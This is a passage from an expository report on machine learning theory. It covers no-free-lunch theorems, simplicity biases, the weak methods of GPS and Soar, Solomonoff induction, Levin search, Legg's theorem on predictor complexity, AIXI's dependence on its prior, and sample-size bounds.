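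The assumption can also make the learner's predictions worse. Suppose the first switch controls the lamp but is connected upside down, so that the lamp is on when the switch is down. The lamp stays off in the first test and comes on in the second, so the learner concludes that the second switch controls it. It then gets two of the remaining six settings right, while tossing a coin would get three right on average. To do better than chance with some wirings, the learner has to do worse than chance with others.

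### Why the uniform average matters

The averages in the table are equal because each row counts equally. This amounts to assuming that a separate toss of a fair coin decided what the lamp does in each setting. If so, the learner would be unable to infer anything about the settings it hasn't seen from what it observes.

Lattimore and Hutter point out that a uniform distribution over the sky's possible colours makes green just as likely as blue tomorrow, even if the sky has been blue for a thousand years. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) cites a 1995 analysis by Rao, Gordon and Spears, who concluded that the uniform distribution defines a random universe in which learning is impossible. All learners therefore do equally badly there.

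Wolpert never claimed that all algorithms do equally well in practice. He asked what one can prove about them without making assumptions. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald recount, he also argued that the uniform distribution is not an unusual case. Someone who objects that the real distribution of problems is different has to say what it is, and as many distributions favour algorithm A as favour algorithm B.

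I don't think this move up a level gains anything. If we pick a distribution at random, with no preference among labellings, and then draw a labelling from it, every labelling is again equally likely, just as if we had tossed a coin for each label. Sterkenburg and Grünwald go further and say that the burden of proof is on Wolpert. They see no reason to believe that learning problems come from any distribution, let alone a uniform one.

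Wolpert and Macready make two points that are harder to dismiss. First, a problem's structure is a reason to prefer a particular algorithm only if someone knows what the structure is and builds it into the choice. Second, some distributions that are far from uniform also give no free lunch. Suppose we shuffle the heights of a real mountain range over the map. Most of the ground is still low and only a few spots are very high, but a climber gains nothing by going uphill, because the height of one spot doesn't help predict the height of the next. A learner escapes the theorem only if what it has seen is evidence about what it hasn't, and this isn't guaranteed just because some problems are more likely than others.

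The textbook theorem proves only that every learner has some task on which it does badly, so the objection to averaging doesn't apply to it. But the theorem doesn't show how often anyone would meet that task, and failing only on problems that nobody has or wants to solve is not much of a limitation.

### A bias towards simplicity

Lattimore and Hutter keep the setting of Wolpert's theorem but replace the uniform distribution with one that gives more weight to labellings with short descriptions. They take this distribution from Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that weights all possible programs, giving more weight to shorter ones.

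Lattimore and Hutter start by showing that a free lunch exists. The labelling that gives every case a 1 is so simple that it keeps a fixed share of the probability however many cases there are. If all the labels so far are 1, an algorithm can predict 1 for the few that remain, and with enough cases this gives it an average error below one half. The advantage may be tiny, and they call the result "extremely weak".

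Their second result is much more interesting. It concerns a classifier that finds the simplest labelling consistent with the training data and uses it to label everything else. Suppose that the training cases are a small random sample and that the full set of cases has a short description. Then the classifier's error rate is at most roughly

$$\frac{2\,K(f)}{m}$$

where $m$ is the number of training cases and $K(f)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that turns cases into their correct labels. For a rule that takes 1,000 bits to write down, 100,000 examples bring the error down to about 2%, leaving out some constants of a few hundred bits.

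Nothing in the bound depends on what the labels are about. It holds for a rule of grammar as much as for a rule about galaxies, provided that the rule is short compared with the number of examples. This is why Lattimore and Hutter call the bias universal: it favours problems with structure over problems without, but does not favour one kind of structure over another. (That is slightly too generous, since the choice of universal machine affects which structures count as simple, as it did for Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence.)

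Random sampling matters for the same reason that the choice of switch settings did. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, the cases are the sixteen strings of four bits, and the label is the first bit. If the training data are the eight strings that start with 0, the simplest consistent rule is probably "always 0", which gets the other eight wrong. If the training strings were chosen at random, the classifier would very likely find the right rule.

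Nobody can run this classifier, because Kolmogorov complexity is incomputable. Lattimore and Hutter suggest using ordinary compression software as an approximation. Their result shows that the theorem does not rule out a learner that succeeds wherever there is a simple enough pattern, but not that anyone could build one.

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, also argue from experience that everyone relies to some degree on a bias towards simplicity and structure, "whether they admit it or not". If it were right to ignore that structure, as the theorems do, they say general intelligence would be "essentially futile". Human learning certainly suggests that the world has patterns. It is weaker evidence that people rely on simplicity in this technical sense, since a collection of narrower biases, like the visual cortex's preference for local patterns,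 might explain much of their success.

### Are real data simple?

The reply that appeals to simplicity works only if real-world problems tend to be simple. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (ICML 2024), Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues argue that they do, and that ordinary neural networks are also biased toward simplicity.

Any file that compresses well has low Kolmogorov complexity. Goldblum and colleagues compressed a large set of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes. When they shuffled the data first, the compressed size was 837 megabytes, which shows that the order of the text accounted for much of the compression. If the reviews were a uniformly random string, the probability of compressing them this far would be less than $10^{-1{,}292{,}913{,}987}$. They got a similar result with a collection of speech recordings.

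They then proved their own no free lunch theorem, which makes the role of compression explicit. Take $n$ cases and give each one a random label from $C$ classes. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier $p$ satisfies

$$\ln C - \mathrm{CE}(p) \le \frac{B \ln 2}{n}$$

CE is the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the classifier assigns less probability to the correct labels. Spreading the probability evenly over the $C$ classes gives a penalty of $\ln C$, so the left side is the classifier's improvement over uniform guessing. $B$ is the sum of the classifier's Kolmogorov complexity in bits, twice the base-2 logarithm of that complexity, $\log_2(1/\delta)$ and a small constant.

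The proof turns a good classifier into a compression scheme. A label the classifier considers likely takes only a few bits to record, so a classifier that predicts well shortens the record of the labels. Anyone with the classifier's program and this shortened record can recover the labels exactly. Random labels almost never have a description much shorter than themselves, so the program must be at least about as long as the number of bits it removes from the record. For a million random yes-or-no labels, a 10,000-bit classifier can shorten the record by only about 1%.

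This is stricter than Wolpert's theorem in one respect, because a short classifier can't even fit the random labels it trained on. But it applies only to labels that can't be compressed. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels in most of their tabular datasets and in two standard image datasets, often far more than would be possible with random labels.

Goldblum and colleagues tested a convolutional network, a design for images that detects small local patterns in the same way wherever they appear. They trained it on tables of data from unrelated fields, including clicks on advertisements and airline delays. They turned each row into a picture, with one entry per pixel and zeros filling the leftover pixels. Neighbouring pixels in these pictures have no particular relationship to each other, so the network was in a similar position to LeCun's imaginary child with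 the scrambled optic nerve. It still learned to predict well on rows outside its training data.

They explain this with a bound on how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data. If the trained network compresses to $K$ bits, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the gap is no more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{K \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

A network that compressed to 1,000 bits after training on 100,000 examples would have a gap of at most six percentage points, with 99% confidence. In the experiments, this bound accounted for most of the network's success on the tables. The network's assumptions about images didn't help there, but it still succeeded because training found solutions that compress well. The experiments don't show whether a network designed for tables would have done better. LeCun may well be right that a mismatched bias makes learning slower or less accurate,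 but here it didn't make learning impossible.

To test language models, Goldblum and colleagues needed a measure of simplicity that they could compute. They generated number sequences from small formulas built out of the number 2, the position $i$, addition, multiplication and whole-number division, and took the length of the shortest formula as a sequence's complexity. For example, $(2+i)\times i$ gives 0, 3, 8, 15. Among sequences of equal length, the probability that versions of GPT-3 gave to a sequence fell exponentially as its complexity rose. Davinci, the version with 175 billion parameters, gave simple sequences more probability than the much smaller Ada did.

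GPT-3 could have learned this from human writing, so Goldblum and colleagues also tested untrained GPT-2 models with random weights. The models generated a million sequences of ten symbols, each 0 or 1. Repetitive sequences such as 0, 1, 0, 1 came up far more often than they would by chance. The averages for sequences of 100 symbols were as follows.

| Source of the sequences | Average complexity |
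|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 98.36 |
| Untrained GPT-2, three sizes | 97.99 to 98.00 |
| Trained GPT-2, smallest | 60.81 |
| Trained GPT-2, medium | 48.41 |
| Trained GPT-2, largest | 46.34 |

Each average comes from 100,000 sequences, so the difference between the untrained models and pure chance is real. But it is less than half a percent, while training cut the average by 38 to 53%. I think this is good evidence that the architecture is biased towards simplicity before training, and better evidence that most of a trained model's bias comes from the data. It is hard to see how the architecture could contribute nearly all of it when the untrained averages are so close to the chance average of 98.36.

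### Choosing among specialists automatically

Experts may do better by picking a different model for each job, but Goldblum and colleagues argue that a program can do the picking. Suppose it tries 100 million models and keeps the one with the lowest error on 20,000 held-back examples. They calculate that, even with so many candidates, there is a more than 99% probability that the chosen model's error on new data will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on those examples. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of models. The whole procedure, from data to predictions, counts as a single learner, although they admit that training 100 million models would be impractical.

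Goldblum and colleagues also tried a combination that needs much less compute. They blended the outputs of GoogLeNet, a small image network that does well on small datasets, and ViT, a larger network that does better on large ones, with a penalty for relying on ViT.

| Accuracy | CIFAR-10 (small) | CIFAR-100 (small) | ImageNet (large) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.8% | 75.2% | 69.8% |
| ViT | 72.0% | 48.1% | 81.1% |
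| Both, preferring GoogLeNet | 93.9% | 72.0% | 81.1% |

The blend matched the better network on two of the three datasets and scored about three points lower on the third, CIFAR-100. With a different large network in place of ViT, the loss on CIFAR-100 disappeared, but the blend lost 0.4 points on ImageNet. Generality reduced performance here, but by much less than choosing the wrong specialist would have.

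### What justifies the assumption?

Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that mathematics cannot prove that real datasets are simple, and that their observations may not hold for every dataset. Existing datasets are also a biased sample, because people tend to collect data where they expect to find a pattern. This bias matters less if the aim is a learner for problems people care about. But even a perfect survey of past datasets would not prove that the next one will be simple, because that inference assumes that past patterns will continue, which is what is in question. David Hume raised this problem, known as the problem of induction, in the eighteenth century.

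Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend learning algorithms without trying to show that the world is simple. They argue that the theorems threaten these algorithms only if we think of an algorithm as taking in only data. Many standard methods also take in a *model*, in which the user states what they are willing to assume. In one such method, empirical risk minimisation, the user supplies a set of candidate rules and the algorithm picks the one that makes the fewest errors on the training data. For the lamp, the set would contain the three possible wirings.

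A method of this kind can be justified relative to the model. If there are $N$ candidate rules and $n$ random training examples, the expected error of the rule with the fewest training errors exceeds that of the best candidate by at most $\sqrt{\ln N/(2n)}$. With a million candidates and 10,000 examples, that is 2.6 percentage points. By the same mathematics, picking the rule with the most training errors gives one close to the worst candidate, so, given the candidates, there is a clear reason to prefer the first method. This is consistent with Wolpert's theorem. When the labels of a huge number of cases are random, all the candidates will almost certainly be wrong about half the time, so the best is scarcely better than the worst.

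This leaves open why anyone should trust the model. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think it "highly implausible" that machine learning depends on a single, general assumption about the world. They follow the philosopher Elliott Sober, who argued that Hume made a logical error. Even if every inference needs some assumption, it doesn't follow that all inferences need the same one. For example, an engineer who predicts airline delays relies on what people know about airlines. Those beliefs rest on earlier inferences with their own assumptions, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that tracing these back eventually leads to Hume's problem of induction, which they don't claim to solve.

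On this account, the assumptions are specific to each job but the algorithm is not, since the same method works with whatever model the user supplies. This is close to the division of labour this report is testing, except that the learning algorithm is general as well as the architecture. The account fits neural networks less well, because nobody gives the network an explicit list of candidate rules. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also note that it is hard to separate the method from the model in deep learning. Experiments by Goldblum and colleagues suggest that a broad bias towards simple solutions, which is useful in many fields, partly takes the place of the list.

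### What the theorem still rules out

Across all possible problems, a learner that does better than chance on some must do worse than chance on others. A learner therefore needs an inductive bias, and neither a bigger architecture nor more computing power can replace it. Hirata's computer-checked proof confirms the textbook version of this result.

The fact that every learner fails at some task does not imply that the tasks people care about need different learners. The popular conclusion that every domain needs its own learner rests on this inference, a mistake much like the one Sober found in Hume. The theorems are about labellings, and a domain such as medicine or chess is not a labelling. The assumption that one input determines the label would work equally well for a lamp, a burglar alarm or a bank's rule for approving loans. A learner could master every labelling anyone will ever want,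 and the theorem would still hold because the learner would fail on patternless ones.

LeCun's claim that a learning system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently is therefore true if "small" means small compared with the number of all possible tasks. The theorems give no reason to think that the number is small compared with the number of tasks that matter, and they are compatible with Hassabis's view that a system can specialise to some degree and still be extremely general. To show that useful domains need separate learners, LeCun would need evidence about those domains, such as how much data or computing time a learner with a broad bias needs compared with one with a narrow bias.

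## What does an algorithm lose by being general?

AI researchers began comparing broad methods with narrow ones long before anyone proved the no free lunch theorems. In the late 1950s, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the General Problem Solver (GPS), a program meant to tackle many kinds of puzzle in the same way. Newell later described a trade-off between a method's generality and its power. Bennett and Dietterich's *The Test Incorporation Hypothesis and the Weak Methods* recounts his hope for a theory that would explain this trade-off.

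### The General Problem Solver and the weak methods

GPS worked by *means-ends analysis*. It compared the current situation with the goal, picked a difference between them, and looked for an operation that would reduce it. If it couldn't apply the operation yet, it made reaching a situation where it could a subgoal, and repeated the process from there.

The page *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* reproduces the program's work on a small logic problem. GPS has to turn "R, and if not P then Q" into "Q or P, and R". It first swaps the two halves, because R is on the wrong side. It then has to replace the "if" with an "or", and it rejects one rule for this because applying the rule would be no easier than the current problem. Another rule turns "if not P then Q" into "P or Q", and GPS finishes by swapping P and Q.

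Nothing in this procedure is specific to logic. Given a different set of operations, GPS could also work on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another.

Newell called methods of this kind *weak methods*. They need very little knowledge of a problem, so they apply almost anywhere, but they are often slow. The weakest is generate and test, which produces possible answers and checks each one. If a safe's combination is three numbers from 0 to 99, there are a million possibilities, and a burglar who spends ten seconds on each will take 58 days on average to find the right one. A burglar who knows that the owner used a date (day, month and year) has only about 36,500 combinations to try and needs about two days on average. But trying only dates will never open a safe whose combination isn't a date, such as 45, 80, 12.

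Bennett and Dietterich describe what the second burglar did as moving knowledge from the test into the generator. If a program solves equations by trying whole numbers, a programmer can switch it to a different equation by changing only the test. If the programmer instead rearranges $x + 3 = 10$ in advance, so that the generator produces only 7, there is nothing left to check, but the generator is useless for equations with a different solution. Bennett and Dietterich derived several weak methods from generate and test by repeating this move, though some derivations also needed other changes to the program.

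The trade-off between power and generality applies only to methods that are already reasonably good. Merge sort and bubble sort can both put any list in order, but merge sort is far faster on long lists, so replacing bubble sort with merge sort gains power without losing generality. A programmer has to choose between power and generality only when no such improvements are left.

### Feigenbaum's reply

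Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford argued in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977) that a program's ability to solve problems comes mainly from specialist knowledge and only secondarily from its method of reasoning. He repeated a conclusion that he and two colleagues had reached in 1971, that general problem-solvers were "too weak to be used as the basis for building high-performance systems". They said that people are also weak problem-solvers outside their own specialities, so a chess master is unlikely to be an expert algebraist.

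His main example was PUFF, a program that diagnosed lung disease from breathing tests. Its medical knowledge consisted of 55 if-then rules that were in no textbook. Engineers got them from a lung specialist by going through 100 cases. On 150 new cases, PUFF's diagnoses agreed with human ones about 90 to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and on how close a match counted as agreement. The project took less than 50 hours of the specialist's time.

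PUFF's reasoning procedure came from MYCIN, a program that diagnosed infections. The engineers replaced the rules about infections with rules about lungs. This supports Feigenbaum's claim that the power came from the knowledge, since the procedure could not have diagnosed anyone without the rules. It also shows that the procedure was fairly general and that PUFF was a specialist because of the knowledge the engineers gave it.

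Lenat (1980), in *The Nature of Heuristics*, applied the same idea to individual rules of thumb. "To test a conjecture, draw a diagram" works very well in plane geometry. In real analysis it does harm, because the curves people draw are smoother than the functions the conjecture covers. In philosophy it usually makes no sense. Lenat sketched a rule's power as a curve over tasks, and suggested that making the rule more specific raises and narrows the peak while the area under the curve stays roughly constant. The constant area is only an illustration, since it wasn't measured, and the sorting example shows that it can't be a law.

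Lenat had better evidence from AM, a program that looked for interesting mathematical concepts. It started with about 100 concepts from set theory and 243 heuristics. In a run of a couple of hours, it defined several hundred new concepts, about half of them reasonable, and arrived at prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture. Then its results got worse. Its heuristics came from set theory, and in number theory they led it to define concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even. The same thing happened when Lenat added concepts from geometry. AM's method still ran in the new fields, but most of its output there was useless.

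### One method and more knowledge

AM suggests that a program needs new heuristics for each field, but not that it needs a new method for applying them. *A Universal Weak Method* (Laird and Newell, 1983) proposed a single scheme for which no one has to specify a method, because its behaviour follows from the available knowledge about the task. If the scheme can only produce candidates and recognise a solution, it carries out generate and test. If it can also determine which of two positions is better, it carries out hill climbing, moving towards better positions.

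They built this idea into Soar, a descendant of GPS. *SOAR* (Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom, 1987) presented it as an architecture for general intelligence. Soar treats every task as a search for a sequence of operations that leads to the goal. At each step it applies its rules about which operation to prefer. If the rules don't determine a choice, it sets up a subgoal to make one, for example by trying out each operation and comparing the results. It then stores the outcome as a new rule, a process called *chunking*, so that it can make the same choice immediately next time. With enough rules, it carries out the task as a routine, without searching.

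Soar could run nearly all the known weak methods on small puzzles. It could also do about a quarter of the work of R1, an industrial program with 3,300 rules for configuring computers. Such a system can gain power without losing generality, because adding rules about computers doesn't prevent the rest of the architecture from being used for other tasks.

But Bennett and Dietterich object that Soar combines pieces of knowledge that people have already put into a suitable form, and does not explain how to produce them. Laird and Newell themselves expected automatic combination to fail once the knowledge became complex enough, but they did not know how complex that would be. In 1987 Soar could not take on a new task by itself or invent a new way of representing one, so people still did much of the hardest work.

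Search also remained necessary. Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, noted that programs built on specialist knowledge still used it, except on problems that their knowledge made very easy. Ohlsson (2012), in *The Problems with Problem Solving*, judges that Newell and Simon failed to find general strategies that people use on all problems, but that search guided by rules of thumb is still the best account of how people handle unfamiliar ones.

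These programs show that knowledge helps, but not how much a general method loses by doing without it. The mathematics of prediction and search gives a more exact answer, which differs greatly for data, computing time and program size.

### Solomonoff induction and the cost in data

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff published a method of prediction with about the widest range anyone could ask for. Its hypotheses are all the programs that a universal Turing machine $U$ can run. A program of $\ell$ bits starts with weight $2^{-\ell}$. The total weight behind a string of symbols $x$ is

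$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

To predict the next symbol, the method drops every program whose output doesn't match the data so far and compares the weights of those that remain. Suppose the data are 0101010101. One 20-bit program prints 01 forever, and a 30-bit program prints 01 five times and then only 1s. Both fit, but the first has 1,024 times the weight, so its prediction of 0 counts for much more than the second's prediction of 1. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* presents this as a combination of Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the facts and Occam's razor, which favours the simple ones.

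A learner that considers every possible program needs surprisingly little data. Suppose a program of $\ell$ bits generates the sequence, and the learner always predicts the symbol with more weight behind it. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, because at least that much was on programs that predicted the wrong symbol. The weights add up to at most 1 at the start, so at most $2^{-k}$ is left after $k$ mistakes. The true program is never eliminated and has weight $2^{-\ell}$, so the learner makes at most $\ell$ mistakes.

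A learner that considers every program will thus make at most 50 mistakes on a sequence that has a 50-bit program. By the same argument, a specialist that considers only 1,024 equally likely rules, one of them correct, will make at most 10. The general learner's limit is only 40 mistakes higher, even though that learner considers infinitely many programs.

Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008), in *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models*, give the corresponding result for sequences that involve chance. The learner's total expected error, measured by how far its probabilities are from the true ones, is at most $\ln(1/w)$, where $w$ is the prior weight of the true hypothesis. They note that this error is no more than the number of bits a teacher would need to tell the learner which hypothesis is true.

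This guarantee depends on averaging over all hypotheses. If the learner relies only on the most probable hypothesis, the bound becomes $21/w$, which for a 50-bit program is about $2 \times 10^{16}$. The actual error is often much smaller, but in some cases it does get that large.

No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method. To add up the weights, the learner must know which programs would go on to print another symbol. A program that has printed nothing for a billion steps might print a 1 on the next step or run forever without printing anything, and Turing proved that no general procedure can tell which. Practical methods therefore consider far fewer patterns. For example, the Lempel-Ziv algorithm, used in file compression, can learn to predict some complex sequences but fails on many others that very short programs can generate.

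### Levin search and the cost in time

A general method becomes computable if someone can check its answers. In 1973 Leonid Levin described a way to solve any problem whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. His method, *Levin search*, tries all programs, in effect shortest first, without having to decide whether any of them will stop.

It works in rounds. In round $k$, it runs every program of length $\ell \le k$ for $2^{k-\ell}$ steps and checks anything the program produces. In round 12, for example, a 10-bit program runs for four steps and a 5-bit program for 128. If no answer is correct, the next round doubles the number of steps for every program and adds programs that are one bit longer. A program that runs forever does no harm, because it uses only its own share of the time.

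A program of $\ell$ bits that needs $t$ steps will finish in the first round where $2^{k-\ell}$ is at least $t$. If no program is the beginning of another, the shares $2^{-\ell}$ add up to at most 1, so round $k$ takes at most $2^k$ steps in total. The cost of the search is therefore about

$$2^{\ell} \times t$$

Repeating the earlier rounds and rounding up to a power of two can multiply this by up to four.

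Suppose the shortest program that solves a problem quickly has 50 bits and runs for 1,000 steps, including checking the solution. Levin search then needs about $10^{18}$ steps, or 36 years at a billion steps a second. If engineers build some knowledge of the problem into the programming language, so that the same solution takes only 30 bits, the search finishes in 18 minutes.

| Length of the solution | Search time at a billion steps a second |
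|---|---|
| 30 bits | 18 minutes |
| 40 bits | 13 days |
| 50 bits | 36 years |
| 60 bits | 36,500 years |

Twenty bits of knowledge made the search about a million times faster, which quantifies Feigenbaum's argument. The same 20 bits would lower the bound on mistakes by only 20, so a learner without much knowledge needs a little more data but far more time.

Levin search is nevertheless optimal in one sense. The factor $2^{\ell}$ depends on the program and not on the size of the problem, so as the numbers to be factored grow, its running time grows no faster than that of the best factoring program, whatever that program is. Computer scientists usually ignore constant factors when they compare algorithms, but this one can be too large to ignore. For a program of 10,000 bits, little more than a kilobyte, it would be about $10^{3010}$.

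Marcus Hutter found a way to reduce the factor to 5. His algorithm, published in 2002, starts with a precise specification of a problem. It searches through mathematical proofs for any that show that some program meets the specification within a certain time. Meanwhile it runs the program with the best proven time limit so far. For every program $p$ that has such a proof, the algorithm's running time on an input $x$ is at most

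$$5\,t_p(x) + d_p \cdot \mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p$$

Here $t_p(x)$ is the proven time limit for $p$, and $\mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x)$ is the time it takes to compute that limit. The constants $d_p$ and $c_p$ don't depend on the input.

Most of the extra running time is now in $c_p$, which grows exponentially with the length of the proof. If the proof takes 1,000 bits to write, about as much as a sentence of text, $c_p$ is more than $10^{301}$ steps, so a mediocre handwritten program would finish first on any problem people could hope to solve. The factor of 5 would matter only for inputs so large that even the best program would take a comparable time.

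### Legg's theorem and the cost in program size

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that a short, elegant program could not learn everything, even with unlimited time, memory and data. In his proof, a predictor has learned a sequence of 0s and 1s if it eventually stops making mistakes.

His proof starts from the fact that every computable predictor has a sequence that defeats it. To build that sequence, we run the predictor before it has seen any symbols. If it predicts 0, we make the first symbol 1, and if it predicts 1, we make the first symbol 0. We then show it that symbol, run it again, and choose the opposite of its new prediction. If we keep doing this, the predictor is wrong about every symbol.

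A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor and reversing its output, which takes only a few extra lines. The sequence is therefore hardly more complex than the predictor. If $p$ is the predictor and $\omega$ the sequence, then for some small constant $c$,

$$K(\omega) \le K(p) + c$$

Now suppose that $p$ can learn every sequence with complexity up to $n$. It can't learn $\omega$, so the complexity of $\omega$ must be more than $n$. It follows that

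$$K(p) > n - c$$

A predictor that learns every sequence up to a complexity of a million bits must itself contain about a million bits. Predicting at random doesn't help much, because the sequence can always take the symbol that the predictor considers less likely. The argument is also another proof that Solomonoff's method is incomputable. The method learns every computable sequence. If a program could carry it out, the sequence that always takes the symbol the method considers less likely would be computable too, and the method would have to learn a sequence on which it is always wrong.

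Legg also showed that about $n$ bits are enough. The predictor stores $h$, the number of programs of up to $n$ bits that keep printing symbols forever. It runs all programs of up to $n$ bits side by side until $h$ of them have printed enough symbols, then uses one that matches the data to predict the next symbol. Eventually the only programs left are the $h$ that never stop printing, and one of them generates the sequence. Nearly all of the predictor's complexity comes from $h$.

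Simple predictors can learn many complex sequences. Take a million random bits followed by 0s forever. The sequence has a complexity of about a million bits, but a short program that always predicts 0 will be right about everything after the random part. Another short program can learn any sequence that repeats a fixed block, however long and random the block is. The theorem is about predictors that can learn *all* sequences up to a given complexity.

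The sequences that require a complex predictor are so slow to generate that, according to Legg, computing them is practically impossible. He describes a small program that learns every sequence whose $n$th symbol, from some point on, takes fewer than $2^n$ steps to compute. After seeing $n$ symbols, it runs all programs of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps each and uses the first one that fits to predict the next symbol.

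The short predictor makes up for its lack of knowledge with computing time. After 30 symbols, it must run about $2^{31}$ programs for $2^{31}$ steps each. At a billion steps a second, predicting the 31st symbol would take 146 years. If time is also limited, the original argument applies again, since reversing a prediction takes almost no extra work. A predictor that spends one second on each symbol fails on some sequence that takes barely more than a second per symbol to generate.

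Once $n$ is above roughly 1,000, no consistent system of mathematics can prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$. If such a proof existed, a short program could find it by searching through all proofs and then print the predictor. That program would be a much shorter description of the predictor than the theorem allows. Legg inferred from this that developing very general predictors must become mainly experimental work. Machine learning has become experimental, but probably not because of this theorem, since useful predictors don't need to learn sequences that nobody can compute.

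### Does training get around the theorem?

The code that trains a language model is short, yet the model can do a lot, so training might appear to turn a simple predictor into a powerful one. Whether this conflicts with Legg's theorem depends on what counts as the predictor.

If the predictor is the training code, all the data are part of the sequence it has to learn. The theorem applies directly, so the code will fail to predict some sequence about as simple as itself, however long it trains. If the predictor is the finished network, its complexity can be far greater, because a full description may have to include the training data and any random numbers used in training. The theorem applies to the network too, which fails to predict a different opposite sequence.

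A trained network therefore still needs complexity and gets it from training, but this complexity differs in kind from that in Legg's construction. His predictor requires the number of short programs that print forever, which can't be worked out from any quantity of books or web pages. Training on human writing gives a network information about grammar, chemistry and what people tend to say next. Having a trillion bits of such information does not mean the network can learn every sequence with a complexity of a trillion bits, or anything close to that.

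The knowledge that a learning algorithm collects from data is still the kind that made PUFF useful. In 1980, when engineers had to interview experts and write down their rules one at a time, Lenat regarded this slow transfer of expertise to programs as the field's central problem. Learning from data removes much of this bottleneck, but the resulting system depends on knowledge as much as Feigenbaum said it had to.

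The opposite sequence is also unlikely to arise by chance, because whatever generates it has to run a copy of the predictor, or something equivalent, at every step. The weather doesn't do that, but an opponent might. In a guessing game where one player wins by matching the other's choice, someone with a copy of a deterministic program could beat it every round.

### When a general agent acts

All these results concern prediction or search. An agent that has to act can lose much more by starting from the wrong assumptions, and a universal agent's assumptions depend on the universal machine that defines its prior.

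The choice of machine makes little difference to a predictor. If every program is ten bits longer on one machine than on another, the bound on mistakes rises by ten. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), explains that AIXI, which combines Solomonoff's method with planning, can have no such guarantee. Leike and Hutter proved this by constructing machines that make AIXI behave absurdly.

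For any computable policy, such as always doing nothing, some choice of machine gives AIXI a *dogmatic prior*, which puts a large weight on worlds where the agent never earns another reward if it departs from that policy. AIXI then sticks to the policy for as long as the reward it expects from doing so stays above some small threshold. It never finds out that the penalty doesn't exist, because it would have to depart from the policy to do so. With another choice of machine and a limited lifetime, AIXI considers all actions equally good.

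The dogmatic machine can be close to a sensible one. If the threshold is a thousandth of the maximum reward, any program for a sensible machine needs only ten extra bits to run on the dogmatic one. Those ten bits would cause a predictor to make at most ten more mistakes, but they can make an agent lose nearly all the reward it could have earned. A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, while an agent sees only the results of what it did, so more data will not correct the agent if it never takes the actions that would prove it wrong.

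Leike considers ruling out bad machines by requiring a short translation to and from some standard machine, but choosing the standard raises the same problem. In practice people would choose a prior using what they know about the world, which gives the agent knowledge of its environment before it starts.

Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that nobody should want to ride in a self-driving car controlled by AIXI, which would have to learn about roads by driving on them. Google's driving system would do much worse than AIXI in most other environments, but it starts with knowledge of roads. AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no agent can beat it in one environment without doing worse in another. But this doesn't guarantee that it would drive well, and Leike and Hutter proved that every policy, including doing nothing, is Pareto optimal across all computable environments.

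### Adding generality to a specialist

Generality itself need not make a program much slower on the problems it already solves well, even though GPS was weak and Levin search is hopelessly slow. Suppose a programmer runs a fast Sudoku solver alongside Levin search, giving each half of the computer's time. Sudokus now take at most twice as long, but the combined program can in principle solve any problem whose answers it can check. Its code is only slightly longer than the Sudoku solver's, because Levin search takes very little code.

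A specialist predictor can be extended with just as little loss by giving half of the prior weight to its own hypotheses and half to all the others. This halves the weight of each of the specialist's hypotheses, a loss of one bit, so in the specialist's field the combined predictor's guarantee allows at most one more mistake than the specialist's did.

An algorithm loses almost nothing by being general in this way, but it also gains almost nothing, because the universal half would practically never finish anything. People want a general system to perform well on a wide range of tasks, which requires knowledge about all of them. A thousand specialist programs would provide some of that knowledge, but if the computer had no way to identify which one suited a problem and divided its time equally among them, each would run a thousand times slower. Recognising the right program quickly takes further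 knowledge.

How much knowledge a broadly capable system needs depends on how far its tasks overlap. If chemistry, law and cookery had nothing in common, the system would need separate knowledge of each, and experts in each field would have to be interviewed, as in Feigenbaum's approach. If some assumptions hold across all three, a learner that starts with them benefits in every field. An assumption that shortens the solution to one problem by twenty bits makes Levin search about a million times faster on that problem. If it does the same for every problem people care about, the search speeds up on all of them and the learner loses no generality that matters.

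## How strong must a learner's assumptions about the world be?

An assumption that makes a search faster can also reduce the number of examples a learner needs. Suppose a program has to work out a bank's rule for approving loans from a random sample of past decisions. The bank asks every applicant the same 20 yes-or-no questions and decides on the answers alone, so the rule has to cover only $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, possible sets of answers. We want to be 99% sure that the rule the program learns is wrong about at most 5% of applicants.

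### How many examples are enough?

The program starts with a set of candidate rules, $H$, which includes the bank's own rule, and picks any candidate that agrees with the whole sample. This goes wrong if a bad rule, one with an error rate above 5%, agrees with the sample by luck. A bad rule agrees with $m$ random decisions with probability less than $0.95^m$, which is below $e^{-0.05m}$. The chance that at least one bad rule survives is therefore at most $|H|e^{-0.05m}$. If $\varepsilon$ is the error rate we allow and $\delta$ the risk of failure, here 0.05 and 0.01, the sample is large enough when

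$$m \ge \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

| What the program assumes about the rule | Number of candidates | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ | 14.5 million |
| A program of at most 1,000 bits can compute it | about $2^{1{,}001}$ | 14,000 |
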